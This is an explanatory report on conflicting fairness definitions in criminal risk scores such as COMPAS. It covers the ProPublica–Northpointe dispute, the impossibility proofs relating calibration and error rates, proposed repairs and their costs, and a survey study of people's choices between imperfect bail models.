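# Conflicting definitions of fairness in criminal risk prediction, and what user studies show

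## Risk scores in criminal courts and the dispute over COMPAS

A risk assessment score estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to commit another offence, or to miss a court date, within a fixed period. Courts and parole boards across the United States consult these scores when deciding whom to release and on what terms. Since 2016, the scores have been the standard example of a conflict between definitions of fairness. There are several reasonable definitions of treating Black and white defendants equally, but no realistic score can satisfy all of them when the two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending. Researchers have studied this conflict mathematically and have asked people which definition they would give up.

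### How the scores work and where courts use them

The most discussed tool is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant. *Machine Bias*, the May 2016 ProPublica investigation that made the tool famous, reported that the scores draw on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from criminal records. The questions cover criminal history and matters such as whether a parent ever went to prison, how many friends take illegal drugs and how often the person got into fights at school. Race is not one of the questions. Northpointe keeps the exact calculation secret, but according to *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), a regression model combines the answers and the software converts the result to a number from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and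 8 to 10 as high.

Other tools are even simpler. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, which a private foundation developed and several states use before trial, has nine factors with whole-number weights.

At the bail stage, a judge may see the score within hours or days of the arrest. Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008 to relieve a crowded jail, and by 2016 staff there scored nearly everyone soon after booking. At sentencing, the judge may see the score in a report on the defendant's background. In Wisconsin, Judge James Babler saw a high score for violent recidivism in the file of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, but Babler imposed two years in state prison. One of Northpointe's founders later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing, and Babler then cut the term to 18 months.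 Parole boards also use scores when they consider early release.

Some agencies use risk scores to allot places in treatment programmes, so a high score can help the person who gets it. The fairness dispute concerns the other uses, where a prediction that someone will reoffend or miss court (a "positive prediction" throughout this report) counts against release.

### The table of outcomes

To check a risk score against what actually happened, an analyst picks a cut-off, treats everyone above it as a positive prediction, waits a year or two, and sorts people into four categories by prediction and outcome. Here are invented counts for two groups of 100 people each.

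| | Group A: predicted to reoffend | Group A: predicted not to | Group B: predicted to reoffend | Group B: predicted not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 30 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Did not reoffend | 20 | 40 | 10 | 60 |

In group A, 40 out of 100 people reoffended, so the base rate is 40%. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool predicted to reoffend (20 out of 60, or 33%). The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it predicted not to reoffend (10 out of 40, or 25%). The positive predictive value is the share of people predicted to reoffend who did (30 out of 50, or 60%). The false discovery rate is the share of those same people who did not (20 out of 50, or 40%).

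The false positive rate divides the 20 people wrongly predicted to reoffend by everyone who did not reoffend, while the false discovery rate divides the same 20 by everyone predicted to reoffend. Most of the 2016 argument was about which denominator to use.

Each main fairness criterion requires some quantity from the table to be the same in every group. For calibration, suppose the tool gives only two scores, "60% risk" and "20% risk", and "60% risk" is the positive prediction.

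| Criterion | What it requires | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | Equal positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Calibration within groups | People with a score of *s* reoffend at rate *s* | 60% and 20% | 60% and 20% | Yes |
| Error-rate balance, or equalized odds | Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates | 33% and 25% | 14% and 50% | No |
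| Equal accuracy | Equal share of correct predictions | 70% | 75% | No |
| Demographic parity | Equal share of positive predictions | 50% | 25% | No |

Another criterion, blindness, forbids a model from using race or sex as an input. A table of outcomes doesn't show whether a model meets this criterion. COMPAS is blind to race in this sense, although many of its inputs are correlated with race.

Calibration and predictive parity coincide when a tool has only two scores, but a tool with ten scores can satisfy the first without the second. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a positive prediction covers everyone above the cut-off, and one group may have more people near the top of that range than another. Its positive predictive value will then be higher even if each score means the same for both groups. Her definition of calibration is also looser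 than the one in the table. It requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group, because a COMPAS score of 7 does not stand for a 7% or a 70% chance. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify for recidivism and sets it aside, and neither side in the COMPAS dispute relied on it.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes its method. The reporters kept only people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and dropped anyone with less than two years of follow-up. That left 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. A score of 5 or more counted as a positive prediction. The figures below come from the published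 counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a positive prediction | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica focused on the third and fourth rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score. ProPublica called the tool biased because its mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and favour white ones.

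Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique based on the fifth row. Defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race, so a judge could read the score the same way for everyone. The company argued that one should expect unequal error rates from an unbiased scoring rule when one group has more high scores than the other.

Both sets of figures are correct, and they divide the same number of people by different totals. COMPAS gave a positive prediction to 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend. They were 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants with a positive prediction. The corresponding 349 white defendants were 23% of the 1,488 who did not reoffend and 41% of the 854 with a positive prediction. Among defendants with a positive prediction, the group Northpointe used as its denominator, COMPAS was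 therefore wrong slightly more often about white defendants than about Black defendants.

The denominators are easy to confuse. In its reply to the company, ProPublica itself described the 1,488 white non-reoffenders as people "categorized as higher risk" and wrote that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants had been misclassified. The correct figure for that group is 37%. The often-repeated statement that COMPAS is right 61% of the time contains a similar error. The positive predictive value for all defendants together is 61%, but overall accuracy, from the same counts, is 65%.

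Academic critics agreed with Northpointe about which test to use. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants and compared reoffending within each risk band. In the low band 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants reoffended, in the medium band 53% and 56%, and in the high band 73% and 75%. Once their statistical model included the COMPAS score, adding race did not significantly improve its predictions. They regard this as the proper test for bias because it is the accepted one in educational and psychological testing. The results show that the scores corresponded to roughly the same rates of reoffending in both groups, though the rates differed most in the low band. The test cannot settle whether courts should also care about other kinds of fairness.

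They had two more specific complaints. The first was that ProPublica had reduced a three-level scale to two levels and counted medium scores as predictions of crime. Counting only high scores does lower the false positive rates, to 14% for Black and 5% for white defendants in Flores and colleagues' table, but it increases the ratio between them, as ProPublica noted in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. The second complaint was that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, so ProPublica should not have tested it on pretrial defendants. This may be a good objection to Broward County's practice, but the county was using the scores on pretrial defendants, and the errors affected them.

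ProPublica also made an argument that did not depend on error rates. It fitted a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and whether the person later reoffended, and found Black defendants 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score. Flores and colleagues objected that the model used a later event to explain an earlier score. ProPublica replied that it was looking for an association between race and scores, not making a forecast. The regression is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a gap will appear even in a score that means the same for everyone if the 137 questions include things that predict reoffending, vary with race and are missing from the model.

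*A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) shows how ProPublica's and Northpointe's findings are connected. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended, much as Northpointe had claimed. But Black defendants had a higher overall reoffending rate. If each risk category has the same reoffending rate for both groups, a larger share of Black defendants must fall into the upper category, including a larger share of those who will not reoffend. The disparity ProPublica reported therefore follows from the equal rates Northpointe cited and the difference in base rates, a result that Chouldechova and others proved in general form.

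### What counts as reoffending

Much therefore depends on the base rates of 51% and 39%, which are rates of new arrests, not of crime. Northpointe's documentation defines recidivism as a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years. ProPublica used nearly the same definition, which left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court but kept minor offences such as driving with an expired licence. In every figure above, "reoffended" means that the records contain a new arrest, so a person who committed a burglary but was never arrested is counted as not having reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also reports an important error in how ProPublica built its two-year files, so the two percentages describe those files better than they describe Broward County.

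The gap between the invented groups' recorded base rates, 40% and 30%, could come entirely from policing. Suppose that 50 people in each group committed a new offence, and that police caught 80% of the offenders in group A and 60% of those in group B. The records would then contain 40 and 30 reoffenders. The score would also be calibrated for arrests but not for offending. Of the people with the "20% risk" score, 20% in each group were arrested again, but if the chance of getting caught did not depend on the score, 25% had offended in group A and 33% in group B.

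Nobody observes offending directly, so it is hard to establish how closely real data resemble this. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reanalyzes COMPAS with a parameter for the amount of such bias and examines how the fairness findings change as that amount varies.

The worry is greatest for lower-level offences, which make up most arrests and where there is reason to think that the chance of arrest differs by race. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes also varies with the offender's race, although many researchers have treated these arrests as the safer measure. Restricting the data to violent crime therefore does not fully avoid the problem. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimated total offences, including those that did not lead to arrest,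 for a group of people with arrest records in Harris County. It used national surveys to estimate arrest rates for each type of crime and each subgroup, then divided arrests by those rates. The results are only as good as the surveys, but they illustrate that two people with the same arrest history may have quite different histories of crime.

Researchers disagree about what this means. Flores and colleagues argue that a difference in rearrest rates reflects how defendants and the justice system behave and is not evidence against the score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, so error rates based on arrests are a poor measure of what is lost by making scores fairer. They are right that the data are missing, but this does not show that the groups offend at equal rates. The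 Broward County gap is in recorded rearrests, and the size of any gap in actual offending is unknown. The fairness criteria still conflict for any score that courts judge against rearrest.

### The tools today and the question they leave

Ten years on, most risk assessment tools in use still rest on older statistical methods, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. They name COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment as the prominent American examples, and the only advanced machine-learning system they could identify in real use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. One review they cite found that pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender roughly two times in three. Very few validation studies report calibration. The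 tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and judges often override their recommendations.

None of this settles who was right in 2016. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it hard to call a rule fair if a score of 7 meant something different for Black and white defendants, but also thought ProPublica's finding obliged courts to look for alternatives, such as electronic monitoring in place of money bail. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values, and that putting them in mathematical terms makes them less accessible to the people the systems affect most. A judge has reason to want a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to want the same protection from a false alarm as anyone else. Researchers have asked both the public and judges which of these should give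 way when a score cannot provide both.

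## Why calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold

The conflict is arithmetic, so it would arise for any score, including one a judge worked out by hand. Two proofs came out in the months after ProPublica's investigation. Chouldechova's proof deals with yes-or-no predictions at a cut-off, while *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) deals with the scores themselves. The two results rule out slightly different things, which matters for later attempts to get around them.

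### An identity for yes-or-no predictions

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool correctly predicts reoffending for pN × (1 − FNR) people. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong positive predictions for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

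FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This identity, due to Chouldechova, holds separately in every group because it only rearranges the four counts in the table of outcomes. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, they can differ only in the first factor, the odds of reoffending. The group with the higher base rate then has the higher false positive rate.

Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35%.

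| | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
| Predicted to reoffend, and did | 325 | 195 |
| Predicted to reoffend, and did not | 175 | 105 |
| Did not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 35% | 15% |

Suppose someone raises the lower-rate group's false positive rate to 35% without changing its 195 true positives. The tool then wrongly predicts reoffending for 245 of the group's 700 non-reoffenders. Of its 440 positive predictions in that group, 195 are correct, so the PPV falls from 65% to about 44% and no longer matches the other group's.

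The other ways of equalising the false positive rates are no better. Raising the lower-rate group's false positive rate to 35% while keeping its PPV at 65% would require 455 correct positive predictions, but the group has only 300 reoffenders. Lowering the higher-rate group's false positive rate to 15% while keeping its PPV at 65% would raise its false negative rate from 35% to 72%, because the tool would correctly flag only 139 of the group's 500 reoffenders.

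If base rates differ, the identity allows equal PPVs and equal error rates in only one useful case, when the PPV is 100% in both groups. The tool can then miss the same share of reoffenders in each group, but both false positive rates must be zero, which no court's tool achieves.

A more accurate tool narrows the gap between the groups' false positive rates but does not change their ratio. With a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 10% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 10% and about 4%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 6, but the higher rate is still 2.3 times the lower because that is the ratio of the two groups' odds. In Broward County that ratio was about 1.6, so most of the near-doubling that ProPublica reported would have appeared even with identical PPVs and false negative rates.

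Chouldechova also calculates how the gap affects penalties. Suppose a sentencing rule gives the minimum term to everyone below the cut-off and the maximum to everyone above it. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the maximum term minus the minimum, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the terms are 2 and 12 months, non-reoffenders in the higher-rate group of the example serve two months more on average.

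### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues don't use a cut-off. They ask for three things from a score that assigns each person a probability of reoffending:

- calibration within groups;
- the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups;
- the same average score for reoffenders in both groups.

The second and third conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

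The proof is short. Among people with a calibrated score of 60%, 60% reoffend, so their scores add up to the number of reoffenders among them. The same is true at every other score. All the scores in a group therefore add up to its number of reoffenders, which means that the average score in the group is its base rate p. Write γ0 for the average score of non-reoffenders and γ1 for that of reoffenders. The overall average is a weighted mix of these two, so

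(1 − p)γ0 + pγ1 = p

Suppose both groups share γ0 and γ1. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the equations are

0.5γ0 + 0.5γ1 = 0.5

0.7γ0 + 0.3γ1 = 0.3

The first equation gives γ1 = 1 − γ0. Substituting this into the second gives 0.4γ0 = 0, so γ0 = 0 and γ1 = 1. Every non-reoffender therefore has a score of 0% and every reoffender a score of 100%. Any two different base rates give the same result. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions.

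An imperfect tool gives each person in invented groups A and B a score of either 60% or 20%, and these scores are calibrated in both groups. The base rate is 40% in group A and 30% in group B. Non-reoffenders have an average score of 33% in group A and 26% in group B, while reoffenders have an average score of 50% in group A and 40% in group B. The group with the higher base rate therefore has higher average scores among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders.

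Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers scores that use race as well as scores that don't, so lifting the ban on race as an input would not remove the conflict. It also covers scores that involve chance and assessments made by people. It makes no assumption about where the outcome data came from, so it applies to rearrest and would apply equally to actual offending if anyone could record it. Demographic parity, which requires equal average scores across groups, also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because a calibrated score averages to each group's base rate.

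When the groups have equal base rates, assigning everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions. That score is useless because it doesn't distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people, and a more informative score may still fail at least one of the conditions.

### One threshold and two spreads of risk

Calibration and equal error rates conflict because error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on its average. In a hypothetical example, a court knows everyone's true risk and detains anyone whose risk is 40% or above. Each group has 1,000 people and a base rate of 30%.

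| | Widely spread group | Bunched group |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 500 people at 10% risk | 800 people at 25% risk |
| Above the threshold | 500 people at 50% risk | 200 people at 50% risk |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 250 of 700, or 36% | 100 of 700, or 14% |
| False negative rate | 50 of 300, or 17% | 200 of 300, or 67% |

The court applies one standard to everyone and knows the risks perfectly, but the false positive rates still differ by a factor of 2.5. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) connect this effect with what economists who study discrimination call infra-marginality. We can see the court's standard in how it treats people at the margin, whose risks are close to 40%. A false positive rate averages over everyone above the threshold, however far above, so it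 also depends on how many such people each group contains.

Their data from Broward County show the same pattern. They fitted their own model, without race as an input, to predict rearrest for a violent crime within two years among 3,377 Black and white defendants. A single threshold that detained 30% of all defendants would detain 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among those not rearrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants.

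A gap in error rates is therefore poor evidence that someone applied a harsher standard to one group. But a single threshold on a calibrated score can still discriminate, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with an example. Suppose 20% of people reoffend in each of two racial groups, and the court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. The score's designer separates Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the information that would separate white defendants and gives them all 20%. The score is calibrated for both groups, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white defendants, even those whose records would have put them at 40%. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had built a tool this way on purpose, though they note that carelessness could have the same effect. To rule this out, one has to inspect how the score was built, because the scores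 and outcomes alone are not enough.

### What the repairs cost

A court that wants equal false positive rates can use a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, among rules that equalize these rates, this one prevents the most violent crime for a given number of detentions. Any other such rule detains some fairly low-risk people while releasing riskier people from the same group. Swapping them one for one would lower the group's false positive rate, so the court could then detain more high-risk people without exceeding the original rate.

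Equalizing error rates this way means treating people with equal risk differently. In the table above, the court could raise the bunched group's false positive rate to 36% by detaining 200 people at 25% risk, 150 of whom would not have reoffended. In the widely spread group, however, people are detained only if their risk is above 40%.

For Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detentions at 30% and compared each constrained rule with the single threshold.

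| Requirement | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These estimates cover one county, one detention rate and one outcome, violent rearrest, and leave out longer-term effects of detention. They show the effect of requiring equal false positive rates alone; requiring equal false negative rates as well would add another constraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also expect that setting thresholds by race would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply under the Equal Protection Clause.

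Another approach keeps the score calibrated and equalises only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, looked for the best way to do this. They started with a calibrated score for each group and assumed that neither could be improved with the available data, so they could equalise the error only by making the score worse for the group with the lower error. Their method picks some members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because the people picked reoffend at that rate on average. Replacing a larger fraction of the scores raises the group's error further.

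Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative to this method has lower error, but they dislike the result. The method helps nobody in the group with the higher error, and in the other group it has the court ignore information about people chosen at random. Equalising one kind of error also widens the gap in the other. When they equalised false-negative rates between men and women in a data set on income, the gap in false-positive rates grew.

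On the COMPAS data, the method could not give Black and white non-reoffenders the same average score, because even giving every white defendant their group's base rate would not have raised the white average far enough. Groups A and B have the same problem. Non-reoffenders in group A have an average score of 33%, but giving everyone in group B the group's base rate of 30% would raise the average for its non-reoffenders only to 30%.

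One can also give up calibration. Pleiss and colleagues tried two existing methods for equalising both error rates on COMPAS. Both methods worked, but the scores were no longer calibrated. A judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same score differently for Black and white defendants. Pleiss and colleagues advised choosing either calibration or equal error rates in most cases, rather than seeking a compromise.

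Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest using better data, raising the detention threshold for everyone, and attaching milder consequences to a high score, such as supervision in the community instead of jail. Each measure makes errors fewer or less serious for both groups, but none makes the error rates equal.

### How much a small tolerance helps

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the impossibility results are much less restrictive if the measures can differ by a few percentage points between groups. They searched a grid of whole percentages for combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that satisfy the identity in two groups. With a tolerance of five points on each measure, they found many combinations even when the base rates differed by almost 20 points. They found the most flexibility for base rates near 50% and for tools with a high PPV.

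Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem: if the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues, since a tolerance of five points could still allow base rates that are far from equal and prediction that is far from perfect. One can use the identity to check which combinations become possible.

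This calculation again uses base rates of 50% and 30%, and takes each five-point allowance in the direction that helps most. With PPVs of 70% in the higher-rate group and 65% in the lower-rate group, the false positive rates are within five points of each other only if the tool flags at most 31% of reoffenders in the higher-rate group and 36% in the lower-rate group. The tool in the original example flagged 65%. To keep flagging about that many, it would need PPVs of roughly 83% and 78%. The criteria can therefore be approximately met, but only by a tool that flags few people or is much more accurate. The limits are looser with Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39%. PPVs of 65% and 60% would work there if the tool flagged no more than about half of Black reoffenders, but COMPAS flagged 72% of them.

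Allowing small differences between groups helps much less with scores. Suppose a score is calibrated, and its average may differ between groups by up to five percentage points for non-reoffenders and up to five for reoffenders. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the equation in the proof requires reoffenders to average at least 87.5% in the higher-rate group and 82.5% in the lower-rate group, while non-reoffenders average no more than 12.5% and 7.5%. No existing risk assessment tool separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders nearly that well.

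Bell and colleagues also looked at real data on school exams, loans and diabetes, and from the American census survey. They paired prediction tasks with groupings such as sex or race, which gave 32 cases. In 29 of these, they found a set of people to select that met all three requirements within a small margin. One of the other three cases was a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students.

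The result of 29 out of 32 is weaker evidence than it appears. Bell and colleagues gave their program the outcomes before it chose whom to select, and they set the share of errors in the selection at 30%. They show that a suitable list of people exists, but they leave open whether a trained model could find one before the outcomes are known, as a court would have to. None of the data came from criminal justice.

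### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found that a calibrated score can often yield yes-or-no predictions with equal error rates when a court applies one cut-off to everybody. The two impossibility results do not rule this out, because Kleinberg and colleagues put all their conditions on the score and Chouldechova put all of hers on the prediction.

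The worked example shows that a calibrated score can give equal error rates at a single cut-off. After the change, both groups had a false positive rate of 35% and a false negative rate of 35%. In the higher-rate group, 65% of people with a positive prediction reoffended, as did 35% of the rest. In the lower-rate group, the figures were 44% and 19%. If these four percentages are used as the scores, the score is calibrated, because the percentage of people who reoffended at each score equals that score. A cut-off of 40% for both groups then reproduces the predictions with equal error rates, since 65% and 44% are above it and 35% and 19% are below it.

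Both theorems still hold, and the two groups in the example still differ on other measures. The PPVs are 65% and 44%, so predictive parity fails. The average score of non-reoffenders is 46% in one group and 28% in the other. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that unequal predictive values remain. How much they have reconciled depends on what one wanted from calibration. A judge who sees the score itself gets accurate risk estimates of 44% and 65%, but a judge who sees only "high risk" gets the same label for quite different risks in the two groups.

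The arrangement also depends on the cut-off. At 50%, nobody in the lower-rate group would have a positive prediction. Reich and Vijaykumar's method can work for a range of cut-offs, but the conditions are then harder to meet and the score is less accurate. This is a serious limitation for bail decisions, where judges may set different cut-offs and often depart from the tool's recommendation.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to the Broward County scores and eliminated the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found calibration incompatible with equal false positives on data from the same tool, but they were equalising average scores rather than error rates at a single cut-off. The method shares a drawback with the earlier repairs. It assigns new scores partly at random, with different probabilities for Black and white defendants, so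 two people with the same COMPAS score can end up on opposite sides of the cut-off by chance or because of their race. It can lose information from the original score but cannot add any.

### Whether the measured cost is a real cost

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the estimates of how much accuracy fairness constraints sacrifice. They say that constraining COMPAS need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters, and may even improve predictions of violent crime. They argue, in part, that claims about lost accuracy treat the unconstrained model as the best available. They also report, from a causal analysis, that models like COMPAS add racial bias beyond what is already in the data.

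Whether a fairness constraint reduces accuracy depends on the baseline. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used a standard statistical model to predict violent rearrest slightly better than COMPAS did. A county that replaced COMPAS with a better model and imposed a fairness constraint might lose no accuracy compared with COMPAS. It would still lose some compared with the better model without the constraint, at least when accuracy means predicting rearrest.

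Their other point, that arrests are a poor measure of crime, means the estimated 7% increase in violent crime could be too high or too low. But it also undermines the constraint of equal false positive rates. In the earlier example of uneven policing, the records show 60 non-reoffenders in one group and 70 in the other, although only 50 people in each group committed no offence. Equalising false positive rates across the recorded non-reoffenders does not equalise them across the people who committed no offence.

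In that example, the true base rates are equal, so a score that predicts actual offending could in principle satisfy every condition in the theorem, but building such a score would require knowing who the unrecorded offenders are.

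## Choosing between two imperfect bail models

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 people in the United States to compare two flawed models for deciding bail. One model treated Black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another, and the second model did the reverse. Participants rated each model, chose between them, and then said whether they would prefer a human judge to either.

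### The four properties and their numbers

In the scenario, a fictional city called Metropolis wants to use a model to decide bail for people charged with non-violent offences. The model predicts whether each defendant will appear for trial. The city would grant bail to those predicted to appear and keep the others in jail.

The models differed in accuracy, false positive rate, the share of defendants granted bail, and whether race was an input. Each property had an equal version and an unequal one.

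| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% and 53% (invented) | 61% for both groups (from COMPAS data) |
| False positive rate | 45% and 24% (from COMPAS data) | 35% for both groups (invented) |
| Share granted bail | 65% and 41% (from COMPAS data) | 53% for both groups (invented) |
| Use of race | Race is an input | Race is not an input |

The four properties were equal accuracy across groups, equal false positive rates, equal shares granted bail (demographic parity), and leaving race out (blindness). They made six pairs. In the pairing of false positives with accuracy, for example, one model had an accuracy of 61% for both groups but false positive rates of 45% and 24%. The other had a false positive rate of 35% for both groups but accuracies of 79% and 53%. Each pairing had two versions, one in which white defendants had the worse figure wherever the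 groups differed and one in which Black defendants did. Each participant saw only one of the resulting twelve conditions.

Harrison and colleagues had real COMPAS figures for only one side of each trade-off, so they had to invent the other. The real figures come from ProPublica's data on rearrest, although the scenario was about missing court. Broward County also had COMPAS scores for failure to appear, but ProPublica did not analyse them. The bail figures of 65% and 41% match the shares of white and Black defendants with low scores. The 61% is COMPAS's positive predictive value, not its accuracy.

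The invented numbers cause a problem in the accuracy comparison. The equal false positive rate and the equal bail rate are each about halfway between the corresponding unequal rates, but the unequal accuracies average 66%, five points above the equal accuracy. A participant who cared only about overall accuracy, and assumed that the groups were the same size, would have rejected the equal-accuracy model because of that gap alone.

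The other problem is in the pairing of false positives with bail rates. One model there denied bail to 35% of the better-treated group and also to 35% of the people in that group who would have appeared in court. It must then have denied bail to 35% of those who would have missed court, so it was no better than chance for that group. No city would knowingly buy such a model, though participants had no reason to work this out.

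### One participant's path through the survey

Harrison and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They accepted only adults in the United States who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rating of at least 95%. Participants received $2.50 and took a median of 14 minutes to complete the survey.

Suppose a participant was assigned the pairing of false positives with accuracy, in the version where Black defendants had the worse figures. She began with a short lesson on machine learning, using the example of predicting whether a college basketball team would reach a tournament. She then read about Metropolis and saw one of the two models by itself, with a bar chart for each property. She rated how fair, biased and useful the model was, said whether she would choose it or a human judge, and explained each answer.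 After doing the same for the second model, she could say whether seeing it had changed her mind about the first.

The participant then saw the two models side by side. She said which was fairer, which was more biased, which was more useful and which she would choose. After that, she chose between a human judge and the model she preferred. The survey ended with questions about reading charts, three short reasoning puzzles and questions about herself.

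The charts used the phrase "mistakenly denied bail" instead of "false positive" for defendants who the model predicted would miss court but who would have appeared. This is clearer for a lay reader, but the survey introduced the chart as showing the percentage of defendants the model mistakenly denied bail. Someone who took that literally would think the city wrongly jailed 45% of all Black defendants, when the figure was meant to be 45% of the Black defendants who would have appeared.

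Most participants answered the chart questions correctly, and 54% solved all three puzzles, so they were probably paying attention. But the chart questions tested whether people could tell which group had the higher rate, and someone with the wrong denominator in mind could still answer correctly. Harrison and colleagues call these questions highly limited.

They also used only one kind of chart, and the way data is displayed can change people's answers. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) showed 80 people COMPAS and loan data and asked which facts about a person an algorithm should use. Participants were less willing to include a fact when they saw the data as a scatterplot than when they read a text summary. Because they were judging inputs rather than whole models, the result doesn't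 show which way a bar chart might sway people.

### Which model people chose

Participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, whichever group had the worse figures. They also preferred equal false positive rates to equal bail rates, but only when white defendants had the worse figures. The table shows the three conditions with a statistically significant preference. "Chose" includes people who would probably or definitely choose the model.

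| Alternative to equal false positives | Group with the worse figures | Chose equal false positives | Chose the alternative | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | White defendants | 53.7% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Equal accuracy | Black defendants | 56.8% | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| Equal bail rates | White defendants | 47.4% | 15.8% | 36.8% |

These percentages come from small groups, about 42 people in each of twelve conditions (502 participants in total). Harrison and colleagues say "roughly 20" at one point, but their percentages fit groups of 36 to 45. The first row of the table represents 22 people against 6, with 13 undecided, and the second represents 25 against 8, with 11 undecided. With groups this small, the share choosing equal false positives could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower in the wider population of such workers. The direction of the preference is more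 certain, because the split was lopsided in both versions. Even so, after correction for the number of tests, two of the three results in the table had a p-value of 0.044, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

It is also hard to tell why people chose the model with equal false positive rates. Compared with the equal-accuracy model, it lowered one group's false positive rate from 45% to 35% and its accuracy from 61% to 53%. It raised the other group's false positive rate from 24% to 35% and its accuracy from 61% to 79%. People might have picked it to spread wrongful detention evenly, or because 79% was the highest accuracy shown. But if higher accuracy had been the main reason, the equal-accuracy model should also have lost clearly to the model with equal bail rates, and it did not.

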